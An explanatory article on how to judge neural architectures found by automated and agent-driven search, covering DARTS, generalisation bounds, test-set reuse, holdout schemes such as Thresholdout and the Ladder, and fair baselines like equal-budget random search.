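# How to evaluate AI architectures found by automated search when no mathematical guarantee is available

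## How automated architecture search works and what it delivers

Neural architecture search (NAS) is the automated design of neural networks. A neural network is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic operations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training on data sets their values. The architecture is the arrangement itself, before any training: how many layers there are, what each layer computes, and which outputs feed which inputs. Researchers have mostly designed architectures by hand, with much trial and error. In NAS, a program proposes candidate architectures, measures how well each one performs, and uses the measurements to decide what to propose next.

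*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2019), a survey, traces the idea back at least to a 1989 system in which a genetic algorithm proposed the architectures and ordinary training set the weights. The idea drew wide attention only after *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) reported an image classifier about as good as the best hand-made ones. A later survey, also titled *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023), puts the field's output at more than 1,000 papers in about two years. In 2025 and 2026 some of the work moved to language-model agents, which write and run code with little supervision.

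### Three parts and a loop

Elsken and colleagues divide architecture search into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the search can propose, the search strategy is the rule for choosing which to try next, and performance estimation is the procedure for scoring a candidate. The simplest way to score a candidate is to train it fully and test it on fresh data, but that takes a lot of computation, so much NAS research looks for methods that need less. The search space deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because people design it. If they fill a small space with components they already trust, the search finds a good architecture quickly but is unlikely to find an unfamiliar one.

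Researchers split their data into three parts. They use training data to set the weights and validation data to compare candidates during the search. They leave the test data unused until every choice is final, then use it to compute the result they publish. They keep the three parts separate because each choice made by looking at a dataset fits the result to that dataset a little. A benchmark is a public dataset, or a collection of tasks, with an agreed scoring method that lets different groups compare results. CIFAR-10, the usual benchmark of early NAS, has 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing.

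Zoph and Le's search on CIFAR-10 illustrates the search loop. A small neural network, the controller, proposes an architecture as a string that specifies, for each layer, the number of filters, their height and width, and which earlier layers to connect to. The system trains that network on 45,000 images for 50 epochs (full passes through the data) and measures its accuracy on the other 5,000. The reward is the cube of the best accuracy over the last five epochs. Reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded outputs more likely, adjusts the controller towards strings that scored well, and the controller then proposes the next batch. Zoph and Le trained 800 networks at once on 800 graphics processors (GPUs) and tried 12,800 architectures in total.

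They took the architecture with the best validation accuracy, tried out a small grid of learning rates and similar settings on it, trained the best version to convergence and only then computed a test error. Their best CIFAR-10 model got 3.65% of the test images wrong, 0.09 percentage points better than the previous best network of a similar scheme. (The same results table also has a hand-designed network, a variant of DenseNet, at 3.46%.)

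Other strategies follow the same loop. An evolutionary search, for instance, keeps a population of architectures. It picks a parent, makes a small mutation such as adding a layer or a connection, trains and scores the offspring, and adds it to the population.

### Searching for a cell

Searching over whole networks is slow, and good hand-made networks tend to repeat one block many times. Many searches therefore design only a small block, called a cell, and stack copies of it in a fixed layout. Cells also transfer well to other datasets. Researchers can find one on CIFAR-10 and then stack more copies of it for ImageNet, a far larger photograph benchmark.

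*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) defined a cell space that became one of the two most popular. Its cell for images has seven nodes, each holding intermediate results. Two nodes bring in the outputs of the two preceding cells, four middle nodes apply operations, and one collects the output. Each middle node takes input from two earlier nodes and applies one of seven operations to each input: four kinds of convolution (a filter that slides across the image), two kinds of pooling (a summary of neighbouring values) or a plain copy.

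This space holds roughly 10¹⁸ architectures. The four working nodes in a cell can pick their pairs of inputs in 1, 3, 6 and 10 ways, which multiply to 180, and each node has 7 × 7 choices of operations, so there are 180 × 49⁴, or about a billion, possible cells. A network needs two cell designs, one that preserves the resolution of the image and one that halves it, so the number of architectures is about a billion squared. Scoring them all at one second each would take about 30 billion years.

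Liu and colleagues got around this by not testing candidates one at a time. While their search runs, every possible connection carries a blend of all the candidate operations, including an eighth, "zero", which stands for no connection:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} p_o \, o(x), \qquad p_o > 0, \quad \sum_o p_o = 1$$

Here $x$ is the input to the connection, $o(x)$ is the output of one operation, and $p_o$ is that operation's share of the blend. Because the shares vary smoothly, gradient descent (the usual method for training weights) can adjust them too. The search alternates between adjusting the weights to reduce the error on one half of the training images and adjusting the shares to reduce it on the other half. At the end, each working node keeps its two strongest connections, with the strongest operation on each. All the candidates use a single set of weights, a shortcut called weight sharing.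 White and colleagues point out that the three-part description doesn't fit methods of this kind, because strategy and scoring are part of the same computation.

Automated architecture search can take very little compute. The DARTS search took four GPU-days, against 3,150 for the evolutionary search behind AmoebaNet, an earlier leader, and the test errors were close, at 2.76% for DARTS and 2.55% for the best AmoebaNet version. But the search never scored the network that reached 2.76%. It used a small network of 8 cells, trained for 50 epochs. For the final test, Liu and colleagues discarded the weights, stacked 20 cells and trained for 600 epochs.

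### One architecture, many networks

Strictly speaking, a cell has no error rate. Only a trained network has one, meaning an architecture together with the weights that one particular training run gave it. Between the two stands the training recipe: the data, the optimiser (the rule for updating weights), the learning rate and its schedule, the augmentation (random crops and flips of the images, for example) and the length of training. White and colleagues build this into their definition of NAS, which takes the dataset and the training pipeline as given and looks for

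$$\min_{a \in A} L_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_{w} L_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

For each architecture $a$ in the space $A$, the search finds the weights $w$ that minimize the training error $L_{\text{train}}$. It then chooses the architecture whose trained weights give the smallest validation error $L_{\text{val}}$. Changing the pipeline may change which architecture is chosen.

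Even with a fixed training recipe, an architecture's error varies between runs, because each run starts from different random weights and ends in a different network. The 2.76% error for the DARTS cell is an average over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.09 percentage points. This is the same size as the margin that Zoph and Le reported over earlier work.

The recipe can move it much further. The clearest example in the DARTS paper comes from language modelling, where the usual score is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a test text. A model that always split its probability evenly among 60 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 60. Lower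 is better, and two perplexities are comparable only if they were measured on the same text, split into the same tokens.

Liu and colleagues compared their own language-model cell with one from ENAS, an earlier search method, on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The ENAS team's released code gave a test perplexity of 63.1. When Liu and colleagues trained the ENAS cell with their own recipe, perplexity fell to 58.6, with the number of weights unchanged at 24 million. Their own cell reached 55.7 under that recipe. The change of recipe therefore lowered perplexity by 4.5 points, and the change of cell lowered it by another 2.9. Comparing 55.7 directly with 63.1 would credit the new cell with the full 7.4 points, more than twice its contribution.

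### Agents that write the architecture

Unlike the searches described so far, which choose from predefined options, agent-driven search has a language model write the architecture as program code, so it can in principle produce any architecture. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes a minimal version, a prototype by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The agent edits a training script, runs it for exactly five minutes, reads the validation score, and then keeps or undoes the edit.

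In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent spend about ten weeks designing an image model under an unusual restriction on how the model may combine information from different parts of the picture. On each pass, the agent read its research log, proposed a single change with a written reason, edited the code, submitted a training job and stopped. When the job finished, it recorded the result. If the new score beat the current best, the change became part of the new baseline; otherwise, the agent reverted it. The agent ran roughly 100 experiments, using 2,400 GPU-hours. They report that it produced a strong design on small benchmarks and a usable one on ImageNet, though short of the state of the art. One early idea accounted for about 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10.

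They also trace much of the agent's caution to the keep-or-revert rule, which amounts to greedy hill climbing: it reverts any change that helps only in combination with another. This rule is the project's search strategy, though nobody set out to design one. In larger systems, the strategy is explicit. According to *AgentDiscover* (2026), a human-designed algorithm usually selects which past candidates to show the language model, the model writes a new candidate from them, and an evaluator scores it. Some systems also divide the writing between agents. In *EvoTreeNAD* (2026), by Yu, Jiu and colleagues, an Idea Agent proposes a modification and a Code Agent implements it.

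The search space may be less open than it appears. Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* that current language models have trouble writing complex architectures that run, and that their proposals cluster around a few patterns from their training data. Human instructions can also steer the search. In the last phase of Safdar and Saadeldin's run, the instructions listed five example directions, and the agent tried adaptations of all five.

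Agents also make it harder to separate the architecture from the training recipe, because a training script contains both and an edit to it may improve either. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) presents AgentNAS, a system whose agents propose each architecture along with its own optimiser, learning rate and training length. Yu and colleagues count the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) as part of the architecture when the model's code defines it.

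### Linear attention

Some of the most ambitious agent-driven searches work on linear attention. Most large language models are transformers, which use standard attention, an operation that compares each token with all the tokens before it. The computation for attention therefore grows with the square of the text's length. For a model with a billion weights reading about 8,000 tokens, *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) puts the transformer's total computation at about 18% more than that of Mamba, a design whose computation grows in proportion to length. The gap widens as texts get longer.

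Linear attention replaces the comparison with a fixed-size memory, a matrix $S$ that the model updates token by token. In the simplest form, each token produces three vectors, a key $k$, a value $v$ and a query $q$. The model adds the new key-value pair to memory, $S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$, and reads out $S_t q_t$. Every token takes the same amount of computation, however long the text. But because the memory has to hold more and more without growing, older details become less precise. DeltaNet, a well-known variant, looks up what the memory already returns for the new key and then writes only a correction. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used DeltaNet as the baseline for ASI-Arch, an agent system that ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention.

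### What comes out

Liquid AI used automated search to design a product, the family of small language models for phones and laptops described in its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025). The company trained candidate architectures, scored them on more than 50 internal evaluations, timed them on a Samsung phone and an AMD laptop processor, and dropped any that exceeded its limits on speed or memory. The search repeatedly produced the same simple design, in which most layers are short convolutions and a few are attention. The 1.2-billion-weight model, for example, has 16 layers, six of them with attention.

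In its own measurements, Liquid AI reports speeds up to twice those of similar-sized models on ordinary processors. However, its table for a newer Samsung phone shows Google's Gemma 3 1B processing prompts faster than Liquid AI's 1.2-billion-parameter model. The company also says that an earlier search it ran optimised easily computed proxies, using perplexity for quality and cache size for efficiency, and that improvements on these did not carry over reliably to real tasks and devices.

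Liquid AI suggests that the design works because, once a few attention layers handle long-range recall, short convolutions supply most of what more elaborate alternatives would add. That may well be right, but the company inferred it from the search results and did not derive the layout from it. The DARTS cell has even less theoretical support, since Liu and colleagues knew of no proof that their search procedure converges at all, let alone to a good cell. In both cases, an evaluator has a high score and a design that no one derived from theory.

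## Which guarantees are missing and which remain

A proof that an automatically found architecture is good could show that the search found the best design in its space, that a trained network will do as well on new data as it did in testing, that the network meets a specification on every input, or that it will behave as intended in use. Proving one of these would not prove the others, and each is hard to prove for different reasons.

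Proving that a search found the best design requires ruling out every other design in the space, and the DARTS cell space holds about 10¹⁸ of them. Researchers cannot reliably tell how well an architecture will perform without training it, so they cannot rule out large regions of the space untested. In a few small spaces, they have trained every architecture and can look up the best one, but that result holds only for one training recipe and one validation set.

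Formal verification proves by computation that a trained network meets a specification for every input in a stated set. It works for small networks and narrow properties, but the computation required grows steeply with the size of the network, and most tasks have no specification to check. For example, nobody has defined a photograph of a cat in terms of pixel values. Proving that a network behaves as intended is even harder, because the proof requires an exact statement of the intention and of the conditions of use. No such statement exists for a language model that people will use for purposes its makers never considered.

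Mathematics has more to offer on new data, although the most useful result applies only after testing.

### Why the size of a network proves little

A generalisation bound is a proven limit on the gap between a network's error on a sample of data and its average error over the distribution the sample came from, called its true error. The classical way to get a bound before any testing is to count the networks that training could have produced. The more there are, the more likely it is that one of them fits the training data by luck.

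For modern networks the count is hopeless. Take a network with 3 million weights, each stored in 32 bits. Training could end in any of $2^{96{,}000{,}000}$ networks, and with 50,000 training images the bound on the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{96{,}000{,}000 \times \ln 2}{2 \times 50{,}000}} \approx 25.8$$

That is 2,580 percentage points, though an error rate cannot exceed 100. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 13 billion images. More refined measures of size have the same problem, because large networks can fit even training images with random labels. A bound that depends only on size must also cover that case, so it cannot explain why the same networks do well on real labels.

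David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that every learning method does equally well on unseen inputs when its results are averaged over all possible ways of labelling the inputs. This is called the no-free-lunch theorem. For example, if three unseen photographs may each show a cat or a dog, there are eight possible labellings, and any classifier gets an average of 1.5 photographs right across the eight. Nobody can therefore prove one architecture better than another without some assumption about the data.

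But the average gives equal weight to every labelling, and nearly all labellings of a large set of images have no pattern, whereas real photographs and texts do. The theorem rules out a proof that one architecture is better on every conceivable task, but one may still be better on photographs, and anyone can measure whether it is.

### A theorem about architecture search

Oymak, Li and Soltanolkotabi (2021), in *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Architecture Search with Train-Validation Split*, studied searches in which every candidate is large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Training error cannot tell such candidates apart, and the question is whether validation error can. They describe an architecture $\alpha$ by a list of continuous numbers, like the shares in the DARTS blend. Their main theorem states that, with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-\tau}$, the following holds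 for all architectures in the space at once:

$$\left| L(f_\alpha) - \hat{L}_V(f_\alpha) \right| \le \sqrt{\frac{C(\bar{h} + \tau)}{n_V}}$$

Here $f_\alpha$ is the network that training produces from architecture $\alpha$, $L$ is its true loss, $\hat{L}_V$ is its loss on $n_V$ validation examples, and $C$ is a constant. The important term is $\bar{h}$, the effective number of architecture parameters multiplied by a logarithmic factor. The number of weights does not appear directly, so there can be far fewer validation examples than weights, as long as there are more validation examples than architecture parameters. In a DARTS search with 224 architecture parameters, Oymak and colleagues found that validation error tracked test error almost perfectly with about 250 or more validation examples, even though training error had fallen to zero.

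The theorem makes the demanding assumption that a small change in the architecture parameters changes the trained network's outputs only by a limited amount. Oymak and colleagues prove that this holds, at least approximately, for training problems with a single bowl-shaped minimum and for very wide networks with one hidden layer, where the search chooses a blend of activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions between layers). For deeper architectures, they replace the network with a linearised model. Their guarantee for the selected architecture also assumes that the search has come close to the best validation score in the space, which nobody can usually prove. However, they supply an algorithm that finds a near-optimal choice for a simplified version of activation search.

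Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that validation picks roughly the best of the candidate architectures. Oymak and colleagues note that the resulting model can still be bad. The theorem also covers only the network that the search scored. In DARTS, the final test used a different network, so the theorem does not apply to the published 2.76% error.

### What a test set proves

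A simpler guarantee needs no assumptions about the architecture or about how training works. Fix $k$ trained networks in advance, then test them all on $n$ examples drawn independently from some distribution. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every measured error rate lies within

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. The derivation is short, and Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, use it as their starting point. For a single network, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, limits the chance of a gap larger than $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. For $k$ networks the chances add up to at most $2k e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the formula.

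With 10,000 test examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points for one network. It grows to 2.4 points for 1,773 networks, the number of experiments in the ASI-Arch search, and to 3.0 for a million. Extra candidates widen the margin little because it depends on $k$ only through its logarithm. The margin is also wide because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance in the test results. For a single network with an error near 3%, the usual approximate 95% interval is about 0.3 points either way, which is still more than three times the 0.09-point improvement that Zoph and Le reported.

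This guarantee covers only average error on data from the same distribution as the test set. A network can meet it and still fail on every example of a rare class, or on photographs from a different camera. The guarantee also applies only to the networks tested, so a retrained copy of the same architecture needs a new test.

### Scores that steer the search

The derivation requires the networks to be fixed without using the test data. A search that uses early test scores to determine later candidates breaks this condition. Those candidates depend on the particular examples in the test set, so the test set is no longer a fresh sample for them.

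A contrived example shows how much error this can cause. An analyst submits random guesses for a two-class test of 10,000 images. By luck, each guess scores slightly above or below 50%. The analyst keeps the ones above 50%, reverses the ones below, and takes a majority vote. With 1,773 guesses, the vote scores about 63% on this test set and 50% on any other. That gap is 13 points, while the bound would have allowed 2.4 for networks fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt observe that when a competition publishes every score, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

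One repair is to use a larger $k$. According to *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017), when a search depends on the validation data, $k$ must count everything the search could have produced, not just what it visited. This works well for DARTS. If the training recipe and random seed are fixed, each of the 10¹⁸ architectures corresponds to one trained network, and with 10,000 examples the margin that covers all of them is 4.8 points. The repair fails for an agent that writes code, because a 10,000-character script at seven bits per character has $2^{70{,}000}$ possible versions, which pushes the margin past 150 points.

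If a search sets aside a test set, only the validation scores lose their guarantee. Some automated systems do not set one aside. *MAGNET* (2026) describes an automated research loop that uses one evaluation set to analyse errors, select models and decide when to stop, and warns that this risks overfitting.

### Limiting what the search learns

Theorists have found ways to answer many questions from one test set by revealing less in each answer. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. It stands between the analyst and the held-out data and works as follows:

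1. The analyst submits a trained network, and Thresholdout computes its error on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, say 1 percentage point plus some random noise, Thresholdout returns the training error. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, Thresholdout returns the holdout error with noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
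4. When the budget runs out, Thresholdout stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much any single record can influence a published result. Because each holdout example has little effect on the answers, later networks cannot adapt closely to those examples. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few questions trigger the third step.

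This proviso matters for neural networks because a network that fits its training data perfectly and makes 3% errors elsewhere will exceed a 1-point threshold almost every time and soon use up the budget. The theorem allows any other dataset in place of the training set, so a search could substitute its validation set and use budget only when it overfits to the validation set. The constants in the theorem are a bigger obstacle. To answer 1,773 questions to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten, the theorem requires about 73 million holdout examples.

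Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. It keeps a record of the best error so far and computes each new submission's error on the held-out data. If the new error beats the record by more than a set margin $\eta$, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$, and updates the record. Otherwise it shows the old record again, so the participant doesn't learn how close the submission came.

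An error rate can fall by $\eta$ at most about $1/\eta$ times, so a participant sees only a few distinct numbers over the whole competition. One can therefore count every possible sequence of replies. Each sequence determines in advance what the participant would submit next, so the bound for fixed networks can be applied to all the possible submissions together. With $k$ submissions and $n$ examples, the Ladder's maximum error shrinks roughly as $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which hardly depends on $k$. The guarantee is still weak at realistic sizes, about 16.5 points for 10,000 examples and 1,773 submissions, even with the best choice of $\eta$.

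Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tightened this by returning a single bit per query, "improved" or "not improved". With 5,000 validation examples and a limit of 50 queries and seven improvements, their margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. The same formula gives 7.4 points at the twentieth improvement of a search with 1,773 queries and 10,000 examples. They also tested the restriction on research agents built on Claude Opus, a language model. On held-out data from all eight datasets, agents that received one bit per query matched or slightly outperformed agents that saw full scores.

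When a search runs many agents in parallel, agents that share their findings should also share one record. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Agents that share findings but keep separate records are like one participant with several accounts.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

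In practice, reusing test sets has caused less overfitting than this theory suggests. Recht and colleagues (2019) followed the original collection procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, after researchers had spent years designing networks using the old ones. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. However, the models kept their order, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), which attributes most of the drop to a shift in the data and little to adaptive overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final leaderboards in over a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle and, as Bertran and colleagues report, also found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The Kaggle comparison is cleaner because, as *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes, its final test sets came from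 the same distribution as the public ones.

The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results are only partly reassuring. People who tried to reproduce a dataset as faithfully as they could still ended up with a different distribution, and accuracy fell by many times the 1.4-point margin for a single network. This doesn't contradict the bound, which applies only to the original distribution. But when a benchmark score is used to predict accuracy elsewhere, a change in the data is a bigger risk than reuse of the test set.

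Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of reusing a test set. They trained each of eight CIFAR-10 architectures with 30 random settings of the training recipe, then compared the setting that did best on validation data with the one that did best on the test set. They repeated this over 30 splits of the data. Choosing on the test set raised test accuracy by an average of 0.08 to 0.18 points and left the ranking of the eight architectures unchanged. The top model stayed the same on all five of their image and text benchmarks. This inflation hardly matters when comparing networks a point apart, but it is as large as some of the gains that architecture searches report.

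### Searches with thousands of queries

The Kaggle contestants were mostly human. Fregonara and colleagues chose the 30 settings in their experiment at random, and they point out that random search is a weak test because it doesn't use earlier scores. An automated architecture search uses every score and can run for thousands of rounds.

Evidence from architecture search is mixed. *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) compares two evolutionary algorithms with a simple local search on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset than CIFAR-10. The evolutionary algorithms found architectures with higher validation accuracy. But between 100 and 18,000 evaluations they did worse than local search on test data, because part of their advantage came from overfitting to the validation set. After 100,000 evaluations the methods did not differ significantly.

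Bertran and colleagues found no overfitting when agents ran for up to several hundred iterations with ordinary score feedback. They attribute this to the simplicity of what the agents find. A fresh agent given only the training data and a 32-token description of the strategy came within 5% of the original agent's validation result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. A description this short can contain little information about individual validation examples. But 32 tokens are enough only because the strategies consist of familiar parts that a language model can recognise by name. An unfamiliar architecture would need a longer description, so this explanation is weakest for searches that find the most novel architectures.

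It also depends on keeping the validation examples away from the agent. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents direct access to those examples and told them to maximise the validation score above all else, that score was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports longer searches. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest types from tabular data. One common rule accepts the change with the largest gain on a fixed evaluation set. With 2,000 evaluation examples, this rule accepted about 390 changes over 30 runs, and 75 of them, nearly one in five, brought no improvement on a separate set of 50,000. Even so, the final systems were about 7 points better than the starting point, and the reused evaluation set overstated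 this gain by only 0.4 points. When an agent's log lists an improvement for each accepted change to an architecture, an evaluator can likewise judge the total gain separately from the gains listed for individual changes.

Sun and colleagues also propose a stricter rule, REUSE, in which the only feedback to the search is which change, if any, was accepted. REUSE counts the examples that only the new system gets right and those that only the old one gets right, then calculates how likely a fair coin would be to produce a split at least as favourable to the new system. It accepts a change only if that probability is below a very small limit, which shrinks as the number of possible histories grows. At an overall error level of 5%, the limit for each candidate is about 0.0016 in the first round and about 10⁻¹⁷ in round 200 if the search has accepted three changes by then. Sun and colleagues prove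 that, with these limits, there is a 95% probability that every accepted change in the whole run is a true improvement. In their experiments, REUSE accepted about three changes per run instead of thirteen, none of them false, and reached practically the same final performance. They have not yet tested it on neural architectures.

An evaluator who still has untouched data needs none of these schemes to judge a finished network. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning each into a validation set after use. If the evaluator uses a new test set on only one finished network, $k$ is 1 again, and 10,000 examples give the 1.4-point margin however the search was run.

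## Choosing the claim and the comparison

A paper on architecture search may claim that a single trained network, an architecture, or a search method is better than the alternatives. Authors often support all three claims with one table of scores, but each needs its own experiment because chance affects the results at a different point in each case.

Two trained networks have fixed weights, so only the choice of test examples is left to chance. The minimum experiment is to run both on the same fresh test set and count the examples that only one of them gets right, as the REUSE rule does. Suppose they classify 9,700 and 9,730 of 10,000 images correctly, with 80 images that only the first gets right and 110 that only the second does. A fair coin would split 190 tosses at least this unevenly about 3.5% of the time, so the second network is probably better on images of this kind. Its advantage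 may come only from longer training, but that doesn't matter to someone who just wants to use it.

To support a claim about architectures, the evaluator has to train each architecture several times from different random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the data) and compare the average results. The architectures should be of comparable size and use the same data and training recipe. The more the results vary between seeds, the more runs are needed. A shared recipe can still favour the architecture it was tuned for, so each architecture needs the same amount of tuning.

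A claim about a search method requires repeating the whole search, not just retraining the winner. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) ran one method six times on CIFAR-10 and trained each winner from ten seeds. The winners' average test errors ranged from 2.85% to 3.00%. The first run alone would have given a precise error for one good cell, but wouldn't have shown how often the method finds one. The rival method's search must be repeated too, and both methods must use the same NAS benchmark, which *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) defines as a dataset with a fixed training and test split, a search space, and runnable training code with its settings. If two methods share only the dataset, the one with the better search space or training settings can win even if its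 search method is worse.

### What each baseline rules out

The choice of rival matters as much as the number of runs. The test errors below, which Jeong and colleagues collected from earlier papers, are for AddNIST, a task in which the network must classify each image by the sum of its three handwritten digits. Einspace is a very broad search space of networks built from basic operations.

| How the architecture was chosen | Test error |
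|---|---|
| One random architecture from einspace | 89.9% |
| Random search in einspace, 1,000 candidates | 33.0% |
| Evolution in einspace from scratch, 1,000 candidates | 16.1% |
| ResNet-18, a standard human design, without search | 6.6% |
| Random search in the DARTS space | 2.9% |
| Evolution in einspace from a mix of known designs, 500 candidates | 2.3% |

In einspace, evolution from scratch made half as many errors as random search with the same number of candidates, so its advantage did not come just from trying many architectures. But an off-the-shelf human design made fewer than half as many errors as evolution. A paper that reported only the comparison with random search would have been correct but of little use to anyone with a task to solve. Random search did far better in the DARTS space than in einspace, because people had built the DARTS space from parts they already knew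 worked.

Lindauer and Hutter distinguish random search from random sampling. Random search draws many architectures, scores them and keeps the best. If a method beats it at an equal budget, the method's success isn't due only to the number of architectures it tried. Random sampling draws one architecture and returns it unscored, so its expected performance is the average across the search space. A search that fails to beat this average has added nothing to what the design of the search space and training recipe already provided.

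Comparing a searched architecture with a tuned human design tests whether the search was worth running. In Li and Talwalkar's comparison on Penn Treebank, the DARTS language cell has a perplexity of 55.7 and an LSTM, a long-established human design, has 57.3. Automatically tuning the LSTM's training settings lowered its perplexity to 56.3, which cut the DARTS cell's lead from 1.6 points to 0.6. Another LSTM, with a richer output layer, reached 54.4 and beat every searched cell in the comparison. Li and Talwalkar expect that their own searched cell would also improve with that layer, so a fair test would use it in both models.

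The last baseline is the same architecture trained with a different recipe. In the ENAS example, changing only the recipe improved perplexity by 4.5 points. Training the new architecture and its rival with both recipes shows how much of a lead comes from the architecture and how much from the recipe.

### Random search with the same budget

Early NAS papers compared their methods with random search, but they evaluated few random architectures. The ENAS paper evaluated one. Liu and colleagues evaluated 8 for the DARTS language cell and 24 for the image cell. Li and Talwalkar instead gave random search about as much computation as DARTS, in the same search spaces and with the same final training.

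They tried two versions. The first uses early stopping. It trains random architectures for one epoch, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and repeats this up to 300 epochs. Within the budget, it evaluated more than 300 language cells and more than 700 image cells. The second shares weights, as DARTS does, but doesn't learn a preference among operations. It trains the shared weights on a series of random architectures, uses them to score a few thousand more, and keeps the best.

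| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, as run by Liu and colleagues | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |

With a proper budget and early stopping, random search cut DARTS's lead from 3.7 points of perplexity to 0.7, and from 0.53 percentage points of image error to 0.27. Random search with weight sharing matched DARTS, but only after some tuning. With the settings used for DARTS, its image cells averaged 3.45% error over four trials, against 2.94% for DARTS, and Li and Talwalkar tried several other settings before reaching 2.85%. A second run on Penn Treebank gave a perplexity of 56.5 instead of 55.5. Li and Talwalkar also report scoring the CIFAR-10 candidates on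 the test set, so the 2.85% may be slightly optimistic. Their results show that DARTS's complicated search method added much less than the published baselines implied.

One proposed measure is the "multiple of random search", meaning how many times more computation random search would need to match the method's result. A multiple near 1 means the method has no advantage. The multiple is often easier to interpret than a gap of 0.2 points, because in some search spaces even the best possible search could gain no more than that.

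When a language model writes the candidates, picking operations at random is too weak a baseline, because the model has already learned a lot about good architectures. A better baseline is to sample many independent proposals from the same model and keep the best. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tests this baseline and a sequential variant in four domains, including mathematical bounds and machine-learning competitions. In each domain, at least one of the two matched or beat a purpose-built evolutionary system on the same budget. None of the domains was architecture search itself, but agent-driven architecture searches use the same kind of method.

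Equal budgets are harder to define for agents. In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026), each method gets 250 evaluated candidates, and the random baseline's invalid proposals don't count. Jeong and colleagues' AgentNAS counts failed candidates toward its budget. Under the first rule, a model that writes broken code uses up none of its budget by doing so. Counting candidates or GPU-hours also leaves out the cost of running the language model. In the experiments in *LLMZero* (2026), a system that searches for training strategies, random and grid search got the same number of GPU-hours as LLMZero. A rival agent that managed its own search cost 73 times as much in model calls as LLMZero's fixed workflow.

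When an agent can edit a whole training script, the evaluation needs a further control to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training settings. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) describes a useful comparison, with about 100 five-minute experiments per search. One agent may change anything in the script, while another may tune only the training settings of a fixed architecture. A random search varies the architecture with default settings, and a single run of the unmodified script is the baseline. If the first agent beats the second, freedom to change the architecture helped. The first agent's lead over random search is harder to interpret, because the agent can also tune the training settings and write code that the random search cannot sample.

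### The average architecture

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, asked how much better searched architectures were than random ones from the same space. They took eight search methods and five image datasets. For each combination they drew eight random architectures, ran the search eight times, and trained all sixteen results with the method's own recipe. Their measure is the relative improvement

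$$RI = 100 \times \frac{Acc_m - Acc_r}{Acc_r}$$

where $Acc_m$ is the average accuracy of the searched architectures and $Acc_r$ that of the random ones. Because both sides share a space and a recipe, neither can account for the difference.

On CIFAR-10, the improvements over random architectures ranged from −0.48% to 0.74%, with DARTS at 0.32%. The searched architectures were worse than random ones in 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, and only PDARTS did better than random on all five datasets. Some of this may be because Yang and colleagues reused settings on the other datasets that the methods' developers had chosen for CIFAR-10.

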